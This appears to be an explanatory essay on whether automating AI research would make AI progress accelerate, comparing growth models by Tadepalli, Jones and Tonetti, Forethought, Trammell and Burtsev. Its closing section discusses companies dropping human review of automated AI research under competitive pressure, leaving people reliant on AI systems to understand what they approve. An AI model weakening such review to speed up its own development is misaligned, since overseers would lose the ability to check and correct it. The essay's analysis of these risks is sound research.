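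According to Tadepalli's analysis, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Both conditions held in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

Even if the efficiency condition fails, progress won't necessarily be slow in the near future. While people are the scarce input, automating each task eases the shortage, so research can speed up even if AI labour isn't getting cheaper fast enough. The slowdown comes later, when AI labour has become the scarce input and is spread over nearly all the tasks. Tadepalli's conditions concern the eventual outcome, so they can't be used to estimate how long the earlier phase lasts or how far AI would get in that time.

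The model's biggest omission is the compute needed to run experiments. Even if both conditions held, research could still stall because there weren't enough chips to test ideas. The model also assumes that some share of the work always requires humans, so it can't be used to study what happens once AI needs no people. It also leaves out any acceleration from superhuman research taste. Omitting compute makes a lasting acceleration look too likely, while omitting superhuman research taste makes it look too unlikely.

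### The case for a slow acceleration

US economic growth stayed at about 2% a year even as computing power became 100 million times cheaper. Conversable Economist points out that someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have expected it to make the economy unrecognisable.

Jones and Tonetti explain this with the task model and use it to forecast the effects of AI. They start with total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in the quantity of labour and machinery can't account for. In American private business, it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. In their model,

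productivity growth = baseline + (machines' share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people).

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything unrelated to automation.

The formula requires an estimate of how many tasks machines had taken over. This came from OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, which listed the essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

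As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, which raises their measured productivity by the automation rate divided by 1−σ. With a σ of 0.3, this is 1.7%/0.7, or 2.4% a year. Measured labour productivity grew by only 2.3%, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, so people hardly improved at any given task. Machines received 35% of income, so they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce growth of 1.2%.

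Automating a task saves nothing at first, because a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. As machines improved at the same tasks, their share of income would have fallen almost to zero.

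Computers provide evidence that tasks are complements. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. If tasks were substitutes, firms would have shifted towards the tasks computers do well, and the share would have risen.

In their forecast, Jones and Tonetti let machines help produce new ideas as well as goods. More ideas improve the machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. They simulate this loop twice, first with machines improving as fast as they have in private business, then with all machines improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

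| | AI continues past automation | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial economic growth | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Eventual outcome | 19% a year, after a very long transition | infinite income before 2060 |

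Growth accelerates in both columns, but in the first, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. Whether machines eventually do every task or people always do 3% of them makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. In the second column, income becomes infinite only if no essential task stays with people forever, and even then it takes about 40 years. The delay matters more than the infinite income, which is a mathematical result rather than a serious prediction. Machines may be superb at most tasks for decades while the tasks left to people, who improve slowly, still limit growth.

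This is a strong argument because it explains why so much past automation had so little effect on growth. Its weakest part is the measurement of automated tasks. If the true automation rate were half of what Deep Research reported, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the historical data would no longer support the claim that machines drove growth. Jones and Tonetti also mark their numbers as preliminary. They put the gap at five points in a February 2026 talk, which Balsinde summarises in *Past Automation and Future AI*, and at 3.6 a month later.

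### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the historical work but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect rapid progress, because the model contains little that is specific to AI. Coey was replying to an earlier version of the paper, but the objections also apply to the later one.

In the model, ideas improve machines across the board, whereas companies have a strong incentive to direct research at the tasks that hold them back. But firms have always wanted to automate their most expensive work, and Jones and Tonetti already assume in their accounting that the tasks machines take over have higher labour costs than average. The slow rate they measure is therefore what past firms achieved while trying to remove their bottlenecks. To raise that rate, AI would have to make those attempts more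 successful.

Coey's next, more damaging objection is that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so a better AI algorithm and a better tractor count as the same kind of progress. AI research can't accelerate by itself in such a model, because its results have to pass through the whole economy before they add to research. In Cunningham and colleagues' core loop, a better algorithm raises research effort as soon as the laboratory starts using the new AI model. That could take only weeks, and it doesn't require GDP to grow.

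Coey also suggests that AI could make research more productive, that AI systems could act as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, and that better machines may help people with the bottleneck tasks as well as replacing them on others. The last point fits how researchers use AI now. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, so AI can't make someone better at choosing experiments. Coey concedes that these are suggestions, and that displacing Jones and Tonetti's model would take another model.

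Other economists have built some of what Coey asks for. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which innovations in one field help others. In that model, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's second simulation has the same result, so the two sides agree that automation can overcome bottlenecks but disagree about when.

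In both Jones and Tonetti's model and Tadepalli's, automation raises what people can achieve at a rate equal to the automation rate divided by 1−σ, but the automation rates differ greatly. Jones and Tonetti put theirs at 1.7% a year, which means it takes 41 years to automate half of the remaining tasks. Tadepalli's equivalent for AI research is 1.16 a year, which means that about 69% of the remaining human-only work is automated each year, and half of it in about seven months.

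The elasticity matters much less. Using Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 instead of 0.61 would lower Tadepalli's capability return from 3.45 to about 1.9, which is still above the threshold. An economist who firmly believes in weak links could therefore accept Tadepalli's capability condition, if the links are disappearing that fast.

The gap exists partly because the two rates describe different work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. An AI laboratory can improve an algorithm without doing either. Even if their GDP forecast is right, it may be of little use for predicting the speed of AI research, at least until research needs more chips and power stations than a slowly growing economy can provide.

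The rest of the gap depends on whether AI differs from earlier machines. Bayesian Investor argues that it does, because earlier machines each did one job, while AI systems can apply what they learn in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. That is a good reason to doubt that 1.7% a year will continue, but it doesn't establish a rate of 69%, because METR's trend covers only a few years and only tasks that a computer can score.

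Both forecasts also rely on assumptions about the hardest tasks, which have the least data. Jones and Tonetti chose three possible endings, with people keeping 3% of tasks, a vanishing share or none, because past data can't establish which is right. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling of the horizon will keep removing 60% of what is left, far beyond the longest task in the sample. This treats a task's length as the only thing that makes it hard for AI. But AI could learn to do a month of programming before it learns to decide whether to trust the result of a training run, a judgment that may take an experienced researcher an hour.

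## How fast AI progresses once people are no longer needed

If AI could do every task in AI research as well and as cheaply as people, a laboratory could add researchers by running more copies of its model. Chips can run far more copies than a company can hire people, so research effort would jump and progress would speed up at once. After that, each improvement in software efficiency would let the same chips run more copies. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) treats the initial speed-up and the later acceleration as separate questions. A laboratory's progress could speed up a lot at first and then gradually slow down.

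### How large the jump would be

The size of the jump depends on λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated effort. If research effort rises a hundredfold, progress becomes about 16 times as fast when λ is 0.6 (100^0.6 ≈ 16), but only 6.3 times as fast when λ is 0.4. A 16-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from seven and a half months, roughly the recent pace, to about two weeks.

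But the hundredfold rise is relative to people working without AI, and laboratories already use a lot of it. In the task model with 99 units of AI labour per researcher and a σ of 0.5, a laboratory whose AI can do 90% of the tasks already has 55 times the research effort its people would supply alone. Automating the last 10% raises that to 100 times, which makes progress only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.6. If AI instead went straight from doing half the tasks to doing all of them, research effort would rise 25-fold and progress would become seven times as fast.

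AI progress therefore speeds up suddenly only if AI learns many of the remaining tasks at about the same time and there is plenty of AI labour ready to do them. If AI learns them one by one, most of the speed-up comes while people are still needed.

### Why r decides what follows

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many AI researchers, so research effort R is proportional to efficiency A. Putting A in place of R in the growth rate, R^λ × A^(−β), gives

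growth rate of efficiency ∝ A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β (r above 1) and slows down if λ is less than β (r below 1). This is the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration with ε × c equal to 1, since a 1% gain in efficiency now adds 1% to research effort.

The table shows two imaginary laboratories after a hundredfold jump in research effort. Both start from the recent pace of progress, keep the same chips and have enough computing power for their experiments. The exponents are illustrations, not estimates.

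| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate speed-up | 16 times | 6.3 times |
| Time for the first doubling of efficiency | 14 days | 38 days |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 7.5 days | 71 days |
| Time for all ten doublings | 3.4 months | 17 months |

Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before in the left column, and about 7% more in the right column. Ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient, would have taken more than six years at the old pace, so even the laboratory that is slowing down stays far ahead of the old pace for a long time.

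When r is below 1, progress falls back to its old pace once efficiency has risen by a factor of J^(r/(1−r)), where J is the jump in research effort. After a hundredfold jump, efficiency must rise 100-million-fold for this to happen if r is 0.8, a hundredfold if r is 0.5, and only about 20-fold if r is 0.4. For the first few years after full replacement, the difference between an r of 0.8 and 0.4 may therefore matter more than the difference between 0.9 and 1.1.

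In the left column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about seven months. Real software can't be infinitely efficient, so something the formula leaves out has to slow progress before then.

World population growth also accelerated like this before slowing. According to Forethought, there were about 200 million people in the year 0, and the doublings since then took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and found better ways to farm, which supported still more people. Growth slowed in the late twentieth century, even though farming kept improving, because richer families had fewer children. The AI loop could weaken in a similar way if developers used their more efficient software to serve customers instead of running more AI researchers.

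### What the estimates of r are worth

Most estimates of r come from fields with records of both software efficiency gains and the amount of research behind them. Forethought collects several of Epoch AI's estimates, and Tadepalli lists one for language models. Two more, from Davidson and Houlden (2025) and from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought), are attempts to adjust for what is special about AI. The last column of the table shows the calculated effect of each value on a fully automated laboratory with fixed chips, assuming λ is 0.6.

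| What became more efficient | r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | – | 11% longer |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | – | 4% shorter |
| Training image-recognition models | 1.4 | – | 11% shorter |
| Language models | 1.89 | – | 18% shorter |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | – | 26% shorter |
| AI software, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 7% shorter (from 87% longer to 26% shorter) |
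| AI software, Eth and Davidson | – | 0.5–2 | from 52% longer to 19% shorter |

Most of the point estimates are above 1, but both ranges for AI software extend well below 1. Forethought estimates a 50% chance that improvements in software alone would keep accelerating.

The adjustments behind the estimates for AI software are large. Better algorithms can make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, which raises r, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. Forethought shows its steps for chip technology, where the historical estimate of r is about 5. Counting only human thinking, which makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, lowers it to 3. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable models. Forethought guesses that this might double r to 6, then subtracts 2 because the easiest improvements are running out. Doubling the chess estimate to account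 for more capable models would raise it from 0.8 to 1.6, changing the forecast from fading to rapid acceleration. Nobody has measured that factor of two, so whether r is above or below 1 depends at least as much on judgement as on data.

All of these numbers are also extrapolated from human research, where staffs grew over years or decades along with the computing power for their experiments. A fully automated laboratory might increase its research effort a hundredfold in months on nearly the same chips. We also can't tell from the historical record whether thousands of copies of one model would repeat each other's work more than thousands of people do. And r could fall during the acceleration itself, because a laboratory that made decades of progress in a year would use up easy ideas that would otherwise have lasted decades.

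In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill conclude that the data and assumptions on both sides are shakier than most people realise. They think experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. That seems right, because another estimate from the history of chess programs would show little about how AI researchers behave.

### Feedback through chips and the rest of the economy

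An r below 1 for software would not rule out acceleration if AI also improved the chips it runs on. Forethought adds up the r values of all the feedback loops and asks whether the total exceeds 1. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% if AI improves both software and chip designs, and at 90% if robots also build the chips and the factories. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many new ones they can build, so r for robots is already about 1, and any improvement in the robots themselves pushes it higher. Scarce raw materials would pull it down, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

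These loops are likely to be slower than the software loop, because a new chip has to be designed and manufactured before anyone can install it. Progress could therefore accelerate very little in the first year even if r is 4 for chip technology.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many fields of research at once. In the model, research and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher economic output funds more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

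Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves alone can do so together, as an invented example with two fields shows. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software and 0.4% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.5% in chips and 0.3% in software. In either field alone, each round of improvements would be smaller than the one before. But if software improves by 1% and chips by 0.76%, the next round brings 1.03% in software (0.8 plus 0.23) and 0.78% in chips (0.4 plus 0.38). Both improvements are larger than in the previous round, and they will be larger again in the round after that.

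Davidson and colleagues then run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated, the model reaches a singularity, the point where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Surprisingly, this happens with only 5% automation in other fields.

As in the example of the two laboratories, something outside the model would stop growth before it became infinite. The date also depends on the assumption that recent trends in human research will continue after people stop doing the research.

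The result of Davidson and colleagues holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. How fast it will advance outside AI laboratories is an open question, as it is in the dispute with Jones and Tonetti.

Feedback can also pass between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that an industry can accelerate by itself even when no single company could. One company's discovery improves a rival's tools, and the rival's next discovery reaches the first company through publications, shared software or people changing jobs. Measurements at one company could therefore miss a feedback loop that is already strong enough to sustain acceleration across the industry. More secrecy between companies would weaken that loop.

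### How long each round of improvement takes

The formula for growth on fixed chips assumes that a better algorithm immediately makes AI researchers more productive. In practice, a laboratory first has to test the algorithm, train a new model with it and put that model to work, and this delay makes a large difference.

Suppose the laboratory with an r of 1.2 can upgrade its AI researchers only once every three months. Efficiency rises tenfold over the first three months, compared with 300-fold if every improvement took effect immediately. Over the next three months it rises 14-fold. Progress still accelerates, but efficiency no longer becomes infinite on any date, because the laboratory always uses the researchers from the last upgrade.

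In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement on later progress grows by at most a fixed factor in each development cycle. For a fully automated laboratory with fixed chips, that factor is r. At an r of 1.2, the effect takes almost four cycles to double, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. More effort speeds up the work within a cycle, but only shorter cycles can raise the limit on how fast the effect grows. A feedback loop with an r slightly above 1 may therefore be hard to notice at first.

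Burtsev also considers what happens if a research approach has a limit. Improvements get harder to find near the limit, so acceleration has to end before progress does. In one version of the model, the difficulty is inversely proportional to the distance left. If the feedback loop starts out 1.5 times as strong as acceleration requires, it becomes too weak to sustain acceleration a third of the way to the limit. Progress is fastest at that point and slows over the remaining two thirds. A new kind of architecture could move the limit further away and let progress accelerate again, but nobody knows how far current methods are from their limit.

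### How many AI researchers can work at once

Doubling the number of AI researchers helps only if there is useful work for all of them. An exponent λ below 1 on the number of researchers allows for some duplication, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible, using the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then use the results to plan the next round.

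Some steps in an AI experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't finish any single experiment sooner. Researchers also need to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. They can't run every possible experiment at once either, because even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

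Trammell therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology to the usual growth model. It covers whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents on one project. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the amount of research a laboratory can pay for and the amount it can coordinate.

If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, nothing changes. If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. The table illustrates this for the laboratory with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, once coordination has become the limit.

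| Rise in usable AI researchers each time efficiency doubles | Each doubling, compared with the last |
| --- | --- |
| 100% (no limit) | 7% shorter |
| 90% | 4% shorter |
| 78% | the same |
| 50% | 11% longer |

When r is only 1.2, a fairly small shortfall in coordination is enough to make progress fade instead of accelerate. With a higher r, it would take a larger shortfall.

Trammell thinks the switch from people to AI could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, because AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. This would postpone the limit. Suppose a laboratory can at first coordinate ten times as many AI researchers as it has, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number it has but raises the number it can coordinate by only 50%. The limit then takes effect after eight doublings, when software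 is about 250 times as efficient. In the example with an r of 1.2, those doublings take about three months, during which nobody could tell from the pace of progress that a limit was coming.

Trammell's argument weakens the case for an explosion but doesn't reverse it. An r below 1 still means that software can't accelerate by itself on fixed chips, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that it can. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he lists ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers. For instance, each AI researcher could develop better judgement, and none would leave to found a competitor.

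Variety could become another advantage of AI researchers, but it is currently a weakness. Copies of one model share the same biases, so a hundred of them may all overlook the same idea. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time, and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat others' work. Fixing the time matters because over a longer period progress would also slow as the easy improvements ran out, and that slowdown would be hard to separate from the effect of repeated work.

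### Faster algorithms without broader abilities

Once AI can do all AI research, a laboratory can use a more efficient algorithm to run more AI researchers of the same quality. Research then speeds up even if the AI gains no new abilities.

Abilities outside AI research might lag most where feedback is slow. To improve at treating patients, for example, an AI system needs data on how patients fared, which can take months or years to collect. More efficient learning would let it improve more from each case, but it would still have to wait for the outcomes.

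A laboratory could also use its efficiency gains to train more capable models, which might improve many abilities at once, though no one knows by how much. As a pessimistic illustration, if broad ability grew only with the tenth root of efficiency, making software 1,000 times as efficient would only double that ability. Customers might then notice steady improvement while progress inside the laboratory was explosive.

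*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly predicts that progress will speed up most in fields where reasoning or simulation is enough, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. AI research includes both kinds of work.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* takes the opposite view, that AI gets better at many tasks at once rather than becoming superhuman at a few. It expects AI to become reliable within a few years at many tasks where it used to succeed only 1–5% of the time, while software development remains subject to largely the same constraints. New models have indeed tended to improve on many benchmarks together, but Claude's results at speeding up training code look very much like superhuman performance at a narrow task. Past models may also have improved broadly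 because developers trained them for many uses, which a laboratory would have less reason to do if it put most of its effort into speeding up its own research.

### Why developers might keep people in the loop

Even if AI could do all of AI research, developers and regulators would still have to decide whether to let it. Forethought did not account for regulation or deliberate slowdowns when it estimated the odds of acceleration, and it says these possibilities lower the overall odds.

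Removing people is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. Burtsev's model includes the fraction of AI's possible contribution that survives testing and review and ends up in the next model. That fraction can be high in a laboratory with many human reviewers, if they work efficiently, and low in a laboratory with none, if most of what its AI produces fails its tests. With an r of 1.2, the acceleration sustains itself only if about 83% of the gain gets through, so reviewers who rejected more than a sixth of the useful improvements, perhaps because they couldn't confirm that the changes were safe, would make it fade.

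Unlike strict review, slow review doesn't change which side of the threshold the loop is on, but it lengthens the cycle by a larger proportion as AI gets faster. If AI takes 60 days to develop a new model and people take five to review it, the review adds 8% to the cycle. If AI needs only six days, the same review adds 83%. Companies would therefore be most tempted to drop human review when progress was fastest and there was most to check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration to living through the past century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

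A company that expects its rivals to drop human review has an extra reason to do the same. In their paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson recommend monitoring for early signs of a software-driven acceleration and putting strong technical safeguards in place before AI research is automated. Developers could also reduce the delay from human review by having people approve research goals and large training runs, which come up much less often than individual experiments, while AI systems check the experiments. However, people would then depend on AI systems for most of what they knew about the research they were approving.
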